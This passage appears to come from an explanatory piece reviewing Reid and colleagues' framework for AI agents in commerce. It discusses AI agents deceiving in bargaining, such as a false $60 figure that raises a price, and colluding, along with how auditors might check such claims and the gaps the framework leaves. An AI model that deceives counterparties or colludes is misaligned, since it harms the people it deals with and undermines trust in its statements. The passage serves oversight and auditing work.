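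Reid and colleagues use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying that agents have human-like intent. For deceptive bargaining, this suggests checking claims against records and outcomes instead of trying to determine what a model intended. An auditor could establish that the $60 figure was false and that it raised the price. Deciding whether the agent stated it in order to raise the price would require further evidence, such as results from the behavioural test that Sahbane and colleagues propose.

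The framework leaves out two cases that matter for fraud. It doesn't examine failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as when a company tells its agent to lie despite a marketplace ban. It also doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the sale of a second-hand laptop. Reid and colleagues also identify gaps in the evidence and in the infrastructure their controls depend on, including standards for agent identity.
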